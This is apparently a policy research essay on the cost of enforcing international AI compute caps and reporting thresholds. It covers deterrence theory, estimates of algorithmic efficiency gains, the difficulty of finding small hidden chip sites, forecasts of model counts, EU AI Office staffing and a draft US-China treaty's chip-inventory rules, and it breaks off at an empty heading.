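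Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), which explains the paper, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, which is cheaper than complying, so both violate. If the enforcer could punish two people, both would comply and it would punish nobody. It can get the same result without extra capacity by announcing that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al then complies, which leaves Bob certain of punishment if he violates, so he complies too. In theory, this works with a queue of any length, in which the enforcer punishes the first violator in line.

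With ten people and no announced order, the enforcer would have to be able to punish seven of them to make compliance worthwhile when everyone is violating. Once everyone complies, being able to punish one person is enough to deter any of them from violating alone. But this compliance is fragile, because if two people violate together, each again expects to pay only $7.50, and the others then have no reason to comply.

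According to *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman's report for the US Justice Department, very lenient and very severe systems both punish little in total, while moderate ones punish the most. The report recommends concentrating enforcement on particular offences, offenders, times and places, and telling potential offenders directly what will happen to them if they offend.

Prieger and colleagues' work on tobacco shows that when policy changes raise the rewards of illicit trade, enforcement has more effect before the illegal market grows than after. This favours spending heavily in the first years of a compute limit, before smugglers have built up suppliers and customers.

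In the example of Al and Bob, the enforcer always knows who has broken the rules and lacks only the means to punish everyone. With compute, detecting violations is often harder than punishing them. Tipping might greatly reduce the cost of fines, prosecutions and sanctions, but inspectors would still have to check compliant sites often enough to make the threat of punishment believable.

### Whether states need policing

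Nobody can fine a powerful state the way a government can fine a company, and when penalties are small, the formula requires a high probability of detection. If a state caught breaking a treaty loses its gain and suffers retaliation worth a quarter of that gain, the detection probability has to exceed 80% to deter it. If the state keeps the gain even when caught, as it might keep a model it had already trained, no detection probability is high enough. Tsebelis similarly concludes that a target of economic sanctions will misbehave all the time if the sanctions cost it less than it gains by misbehaving.

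Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that deterrence is the wrong model for most treaties. States usually sign agreements that suit their interests, and keeping to them saves the effort of deciding afresh each time. Violations result less often from a calculated decision to cheat than from unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, or the time it takes to change how an economy works. Chayes and Chayes would therefore manage compliance through transparency, technical help and ways to settle disputes, rather than through sanctions, which they consider costly and seldom effective.

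George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states do comply with most treaties and seldom punish one another, but that this is because the treaties are shallow. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer greater benefits from cooperation but also a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. On this view, high compliance with undemanding treaties is very weak evidence that states would comply with demanding ones.

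A strict compute cap is unlikely to hold through goodwill alone, because an agreement needs more enforcement the further it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. A rule that asks governments to publish the size of large training runs would change little for a country that already collects the figures. A ban on training more capable models would change a great deal for a country whose developers were in the lead, but rather little for a country with no such developers. Enforcement might therefore have to concentrate on a few states.

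Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive about the rest. Threatening sanctions won't speed up a government that has too few engineers to register its data centres. Training its officials could turn uncertain sites into known ones and cut the cost of later inspections. Clear definitions would prevent disputes such as whether two linked data centres count as one site. These costs fall mostly in the early years, whereas the temptation that worries Downs and his co-authors lasts as long as the forbidden models are valuable.

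### What makes the cost rise, level off or fall

In the formula, only the number of sites can raise the cost without limit. The detection probability can't exceed 100%, so if it starts at 20%, a rising gain can multiply the cost by five at most. If the gain keeps doubling while the penalty stays fixed, the required probability rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%, and each doubling raises the cost by a smaller percentage. At 80%, inspectors visit most sites every year, and permanent monitoring equipment may be cheaper.

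That would turn part of the cost into a fixed cost, which doesn't depend on how many people break the rule. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, distinguish fixed costs from variable costs, such as prosecutions, which rise with the number of offenders. They find that the best fine should rise to reflect variable costs, but that fixed costs don't directly affect it. Good compliance can reduce the variable costs almost to zero, but the fixed costs remain, and they level off only if the number of places to monitor stops growing.

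In the worked example, the number of sites grows tenfold and the gain doubles, so the cost of each inspection would have to fall by 94% for the total cost to stay constant. If the penalty rose in proportion to the gain, the cost of each inspection would have to fall by 90%. Fines rarely rise this way by themselves, but the penalty of losing legal access to chips might, because the same shortage that makes smuggling profitable also makes legal access more valuable. The threat of losing access would work best on large developers that expect to need chips for many years. It would do little to deter a group that needed only one forbidden run, or a state that could make its own chips.

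## How a fixed compute cap weakens as training gets cheaper

Even if nobody buys another chip, better training methods increase the number of sites that inspectors have to check, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. How quickly that number grows depends on how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves. Central estimates range from about 2-fold to 60-fold per year.

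### How researchers measure efficiency

Early measurements came from image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Their result depended on the performance target they chose, because early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need enormous amounts to reach a hard one. The share of progress attributed to better algorithms therefore rises with the difficulty of the target, from very little to nearly all.

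For language models, the usual estimate became that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several such estimates, the requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell 2.7-fold each year (1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length.

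Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k averages 0.168 across families of Meta's Llama models whose members share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore keep C constant while ln F fell by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, a year, which means dividing F by about 6. The least certain input is k, because it comes from only 12 models. Two of the three Llama families imply dividing F by 4 and 5 each year, while the third implies dividing it by 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

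*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method that doesn't need the equation. For each level of ability, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. On the median line for 2023 to 2025, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. On an average with weights that Scher chose, it fell about 60-fold a year. He calls this catch-up progress because it shows how fast others can match what somebody has already achieved. As a check, he compared two Chinese models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute.

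The individual trend lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2× to 30,000× per year, so their exact average deserves little weight. Scher's own overall estimate is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A critic in the comments objected that developers tune newer models to do well on tests, and pointed out that reasoning models use more compute after training, so their training compute understates the total compute behind their ability. The critic still thought 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress, and predicted that the compute needed for one level of ability would fall about 13-fold by September 2026.

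Estimates from 2026 haven't settled how fast the compute needed for training falls. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and accepts that his earlier assumption that every laboratory had equally good algorithms could have badly distorted the results. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that advances shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The smallest amount of compute any major developer needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold over about two years.

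Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that on four of six tests, the best scores earlier models achieved with a given pretraining budget were still a good guide to later models. This is a reason to expect slower progress in some areas. In mathematical reasoning, however, scores for the same budget kept rising. A regulator worried about one ability therefore needs the rate of progress for that ability, which may be far from the average.

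### What cheaper hardware adds

Chips also improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a figure of about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year. Unlike better algorithms, better chips don't let a group train a more capable model under a cap set in H100-equivalents, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. They do make the permitted capacity less expensive. The price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $228,000 three years later, so more groups could afford a site just under the limit. If the rule limited the number of chips or dollars instead, better hardware would let a group get more computing power without exceeding the limit.

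The two effects multiply, so with algorithms improving 3-fold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the cost of training a particular model falls 3.9-fold a year. After three years, a job that needed $500,000 worth of chips needs about $8,400 worth. The price of using AI has fallen even faster in some cases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports declines of 9- to 900-fold a year for a fixed level of ability. But those declines also reflect hardware and commercial pricing, and once researchers adjust for hardware, the part due to algorithms is close to the pretraining rate.

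### The 16-chip limit, year by year

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares better algorithms to having more hardware. If efficiency triples every year, the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities can do after one year what 48 can do today, and after two years what 144 can do. To give the same assurance, governments would have to divide the limit by 3 each year, so it would fall to 5.3, then 1.8, then 0.6. If efficiency grew 6 times a year, the limit would fall below 1 within two years. Once the limit is below 1, nobody can keep even one H100 outside a monitored facility.

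Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP today. If governments leave the limit at 16, that time falls to the values in the last column of the table.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model, after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (2024 estimate) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 27 days |
| 6 times (2025 estimate) | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 3 days |
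| 10 times (Ho's guess in 2026) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 17 hours |
| 20 times (Scher's estimate for catching up) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 2 hours |

The table assumes that 16 chips was the highest safe limit at the start. Scher and colleagues set their training thresholds cautiously because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the 16-chip limit on holdings may also include a safety margin. If holdings only became dangerous at 160 chips, the limit could stay at 16 for about 2.1 years if training efficiency grew 3 times a year, or 1.3 years if it grew 6 times, before it had to fall.

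The limit on training runs has to fall as well. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, the prohibition threshold would have to drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to the draft's approval threshold of 10²² in 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the same drop would have to happen in 2.6 years.

### Whether past rates would continue under a cap

Researchers measured all these rates while AI developers could work on whatever they liked and had more compute every year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year. A cap would stop that growth, and some of what looks like progress in algorithms may depend on having more compute each year.

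Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by removing innovations from small language models and retraining them. At that scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, while the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain. They attribute most of the gap to methods that help more as training runs get larger, mainly the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which is behind most current language models. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

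Small hidden sites could still gain from more efficient training, because the experiments are tiny compared with what such a site can do. Sixteen H100s perform 10¹⁶ operations in under a second. In a week they can reach 10²² FLOP, which is close to the size at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate an average gain of 2.1 times a year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would fall to 1.7 chips after three years and below one during the fourth. Because of the scale effect, it would fall below one chip a little over a year later than under the 3-times estimate.

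Another reason to expect a slowdown is that the switch to transformers has already happened, so a hidden site can't gain from it again. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models can appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, and not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Future gains at a fixed scale have to come from new methods or better data, and we can't predict from the historical rate how often those will arrive. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated their large-scale figures from very small experiments, and they didn't study post-training.

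Ho doubts that scale explains everything, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He gives much of the credit to better data, including text written by other AI models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the copy kept 97% of the original's ability using 3% of the compute. A hidden site could use distillation to reproduce an ability that an accessible model already has, so the catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year apply to such abilities. The lower estimates are a better guide to abilities that nobody has reached, because there is no model to imitate. Mertens and colleagues similarly find that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance among the most capable models. A group with 16 chips could match old models quickly but still have great difficulty overtaking everyone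 else.

Large developers also benefit from better algorithms. If a rule lets them keep expanding under supervision, hidden sites become more capable but fall further behind the leaders. This helps where safety depends on defenders staying ahead, as in computer security, because defenders with the best models may find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use them. It helps less if the danger is a pathogen with no vaccine or a system that nobody can control. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires large developers to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, so defenders can't count on ever larger models.

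### Whether a cap would slow the research itself

If researchers needed a lot of compute to discover better algorithms, a cap would prevent some of the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Barnett tested whether they do by cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the paper behind each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

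Barnett found that even very strict caps would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, whether he limited total operations to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, or limited hardware to eight H100s. The draft's limit of 16 is looser, so it would have blocked no more than that. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to develop, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some needed many chips for testing. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed Barnett assigns to one H100. Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with most of the progress they measured, so a cap that blocked half of the innovations could still have let through the most valuable one.

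Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method could underestimate how much compute research needs, because papers seldom report failed experiments and larger trials often come later. He also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. They might also concentrate on methods that suit small systems, which are most useful to a hidden site.

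The compute used to develop new innovations is growing about 2.5 times a year in total operations and 2.1 times in hardware speed. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks a cap around that level might slow research. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method with large benefits at scale can look ordinary in a small test, so researchers without big clusters may overlook it. A cap would therefore probably slow the development of methods that help very large training runs more than those that help small ones.

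### Lower the cap, restrict research or accept a delay

Governments with a weakening cap can keep lowering it, try to slow the research, or accept that the cap will work only for a few years.

Lowering the cap requires no new kind of rule, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows its training thresholds to change after it takes effect. Lawful developers give up further improvement, but they can still train models as good as before because a smaller run now produces the same quality as the earlier, larger one. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that tracking gets harder and more intrusive as the permitted cluster size falls. He expects that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so governments that have lowered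 a cap can't expect to raise it again.

Restricting research reduces the rate at which the cap has to fall. If training efficiency triples every year, the 16-chip limit has to fall to one chip after about 2.5 years. If restrictions slowed research so that efficiency tripled only every two years, this would take 5 years. Barnett believes governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. To check compliance, they could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a secret programme hired several of them. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let foreigners into classified laboratories. AI systems that could do the research would make controls on people much less effective. Officials would also have to decide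 which ideas people may work on, and these restrictions would burden even scientists who own no chips.

If the cap is temporary, governments don't have to search for tiny sites or police research. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ would keep that ability out of lawful training runs for 4.2 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2.6 years if it falls by a factor of 6, or 1.5 years if it falls by a factor of 20. Governments could use that time to improve defences and safety methods, then let the cap lapse before enforcement became very expensive. This makes sense if a few years are enough, but Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades.

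A temporary cap could also end suddenly. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that other states might never be able to confirm that every copy was gone. One successful forbidden run could therefore end the cap's protection permanently, and governments would have to let the cap lapse or replace it well before the calculated date.

For a delay of two or three years, a fixed cap with a wide margin looks like the cheapest choice, provided the faster estimates are wrong. No plausible margin would last ten years. If efficiency tripled every year, it would improve about 59,000-fold in that time, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to less than half the compute used for the experiments in the original transformer paper. A cap meant to last that long would need effective research restrictions or a natural slowdown in progress, which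 nobody can promise.

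## How many sites and models supervisors would have to cover

Each time governments lower a cap, it covers smaller computing sites, which are far more numerous than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can get before each part of enforcement stops working, and call that size the enforcement breaking point. Supervisors of a reporting threshold deal with models rather than sites, so their workload depends on how many models exceed the threshold.

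### Where enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody declared.

The first two tasks each have a last resort. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored facility is computing, they can cut the power to all its chips from one place, whether it has a hundred or a hundred thousand. If authorities lose track of new chips, they can halt production at the few factories able to make them. Smaller thresholds make it easier to steal enough chips in transit to break the limit, and could eventually make a secret factory for less advanced chips practical. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the computing sites it would supply.

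Supervisors can't switch off a site they haven't found, so enforcement first fails at the search for undeclared chips, once sites are smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go unnoticed if its owner were hiding it.

The 10,000 figure is based on Joshua Clymer's test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are very little evidence, and the sample had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which satellite detection fails could be anywhere from roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

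Even so, some proposed agreements would require supervision of much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in eight proposals, three of which limit computing speed. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licences for sites from 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 50 H100s at their stated speed for 8-bit work) and ban sites above roughly 5,000 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require licences from about 500 H100s and ban sites above roughly 50,000. Only Aguirre's ban starts at a size that satellites can reliably pick out. To enforce the other limits, supervisors would depend heavily on owners declaring what they have.

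### How many places inspectors would have to rule out

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, the power needed for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. Lowering the size threshold for checks from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 would therefore multiply the number of data centres to check by 8 to 90. The estimate dates from 2023, and its count of large sites is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities.

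If deterrence requires inspectors to visit 20% of sites a year, as in the earlier example, they would make 67 to 265 visits a year to cover data centres above 10 megawatts, and 2,000 to 6,000 to cover those above 0.1 megawatts. The second figure is large but not absurd for a well-funded international body, but it includes only known data centres. Millions of ordinary businesses also draw about 0.1 megawatts, and inspectors can't visit a fifth of them every year, so they would need a lead to find an undeclared site of that size.

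Sales records could supply some leads, because they show who bought a chip whatever the size of the building it went to. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had found the sites of only 15% of the chips. That survey covered only sites large enough to confirm from public sources, so a government that can legally demand records should be able to locate many more.

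Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could also be traced, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably doing ordinary work for owners who have never had a reason to declare them. But if each is about as fast as an H100, a million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000, which inspectors could manage to search for under a loose limit. Under a strict limit, the same chips could be spread over 62,500 sites of 16, and the search would be hopeless.

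The search ends after the first years only if tracking of new chips is almost perfect. If manufacturers make another 20 million chips and 99.9% reach monitored facilities, the missing 20,000 could still fill two sites of 10,000 chips, or 1,250 sites of 16. Small gaps matter most in tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on monitoring known chips.

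The analysis could be too hopeful in other ways. It covers only technical feasibility, but a company's lawyers or a government's objections might stop an inspection that is technically possible. It doesn't explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. It also covers only specialised AI chips. If people could commit violations with consumer graphics cards, tracking would have to extend to a market with far more buyers.

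### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

For reporting rules, the main question is how many models will exceed a fixed amount of training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this to 2028 by working down from the total compute used for AI. They expect that total to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the historical trend of 6.3-fold and another researcher's estimate of 3.4-fold, with the estimate weighted three times as heavily as the trend. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

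Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models, giving the largest run of the year between 5% and 50% of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share about 90%, and models in the next tenfold band share about 9%, in line with data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, developers used about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Models in the top band used 1.22 × 10²⁶ of this, including 5 × 10²⁵ for the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They ran a simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, each time filling the bands with models until the compute in each ran out.

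The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals at the end of each year, and the last row counts only models released during that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
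| Models above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

On the median forecast, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP nearly quadruples between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. More models exceed that threshold for the first time each year than the year before, although the percentage growth slows.

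Kumar and Manning tested their method by reproducing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. Because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, later counts are a better test. Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest of them from mid-2025. That is about halfway between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the forecast was on course at that point. Another 22 models might also belong on the list, and including them all would bring the total to 55, well above the median forecast. Epoch AI has estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it calls the second estimate speculative. The comparison covers only the first half-year of a four-year forecast.

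Outsiders also have trouble counting the models that exceed a compute threshold. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When it has to infer a language model's training compute from test scores, its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could easily put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. A supervisor therefore needs figures from the developers and a way to check them.

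Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The projected count then grows faster, reaching about 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep spending heavily, and 528 if investors pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster and many developers compete. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. The database misses many smaller models, so both forecasts are likely to be too low for thresholds far below the compute used for the largest models of the day.

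The number of developers matters as much as the number of models. Twelve developers produced the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced 19 of those models.

If a developer uses the same safety procedures for all its models, a supervisor can examine those procedures once and then check how each model differs. The work would then grow more slowly than the number of models.

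### Raising a reporting threshold and lowering a cap

Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, governments could keep the number of supervised models at about 25 by raising the threshold tenfold every two years. The forecast has 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, 24 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10²⁷ at the end of 2028. A rule could instead cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, which would add about 15 models a year.

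Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes testing every model larger than those already known to be safe, and slowly raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. Only a handful of the richest developers would have to pay for testing. This makes sense when the aim is to notice a dangerous ability the first time it appears, since the largest models will probably have it first.

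Raising the threshold makes less sense afterwards, because smaller models would go unexamined when they catch up. Transformer acknowledges in a closing note that thresholds might have to fall for this reason, but it leaves the question open.

If efficiency triples every year, a cap meant to hold models to a fixed level of ability has to fall by a factor of 100 in 4.2 years. A cap that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would then be at 10²³. A reporting threshold that started at the same level but rose tenfold every two years would be above 10²⁷, more than 10,000 times as high as the cap. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models had likely already been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about ten times as many as it had found above 10²⁵.

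Supervisors enforcing a cap would have to watch everyone with enough chips to train a model above it. They wouldn't have hundreds of forbidden models to examine, because lawful developers would stop training them. The forecasts of model numbers are therefore a good guide to how much work a reporting regime would involve, but only a rough guide to how many groups could break a cap.

### The supervisors and their staff

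The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Their developers have to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these developers, gained the power to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

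The AI Office may have to supervise more or fewer models than the forecasts count. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, and that it may not cover image and video generators. But it might cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold.

Some of the work doesn't depend on the 10²⁵ threshold. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set dealt with safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. That duty applies to general-purpose models of any risk level, so raising the threshold would not have shortened the second list.

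A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people on the safety team, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a parliamentary answer that puts the number above 40. The office had about 85 people when the German MEP Voss complained about its size, roughly half a year before the rules for advanced models began to apply in August 2025. Its staff has since grown by about 70%, while the forecast number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has more than doubled.

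With 77 models forecast for the end of 2026, the safety team would have about two models per person. To keep that ratio with 165 models at the end of 2028, it would need about 81 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, nearly enough. This calculation assumes that old models take as much work as new ones, which probably overstates the need, since developers withdraw old models. It also assumes that models don't become harder to evaluate as they become more capable, which probably understates the need.

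AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks want a larger increase and have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. Choosing whom to investigate in this way would reduce the office's workload, as a rising threshold does, without changing the law.

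Supervisors can struggle to hire staff as well as to fund them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the office's budget as €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain's AI Safety Institute started with. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales, which can't compete with salaries at AI companies. If supervisors have to match those salaries, the cost per person will rise along with the number of people. Outside experts may relieve some of the pressure. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), but the members advise the office and don't replace its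 investigators.

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and New York will require large developers to register. Registration is cheap and gives the state a list of developers to supervise. An audit costs much more, and even a developer with a perfect record would need one every year. If the Illinois rule covered the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list, it would require twelve audits a year, however many models each developer released. The number would rise only as new companies reached the required size.

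The burden on developers also depends on how many governments make rules. A company that sells in Europe, Illinois and New York may have to answer to all three, even if each supervisor watches only a dozen companies. Governments could reduce this compliance cost without reducing supervision by accepting one another's audits.

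## Inspection, penalties and monitoring devices in proposed AI agreements

The European AI Office can do much of its supervision by demanding and reading documents. Rival states enforcing a compute cap on each other would also need on-site inspectors, because neither would accept the other's documents as proof. Scher and colleagues have drafted the text of such a treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Its cost therefore depends heavily on which duties end after the first few months and which continue throughout.

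### Declaring and gathering the chips

Each country would have 120 days from the agreement taking effect to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. It would send a register of these chips to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the agency had certified their destruction.

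Most of the work of gathering chips into large data centres happens only once. Existing large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but moving the chips could take longer because the receiving facilities might need more room. They also consider a staged version, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build up capacity, but states could use the delay to hide chips.

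Authorities would have to keep looking for new groups of chips after the deadline. Under the draft, chips form a single group if they share a site, have fast connections between them, or work together over a network. Two firms with ten H100s each could therefore break the limit by linking their machines, without buying or moving any chips. Scher and colleagues ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to detect this, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain after the first inventory.

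Factories would also need permanent monitoring. The agency would track each new chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility, and a factory whose chips it couldn't track would have to stop making them. Banning new AI chips would leave fewer chips to track, but inspectors would still have to check that factories weren't making them in secret. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because permitted uses of AI are so valuable.

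### Watching what the chips do

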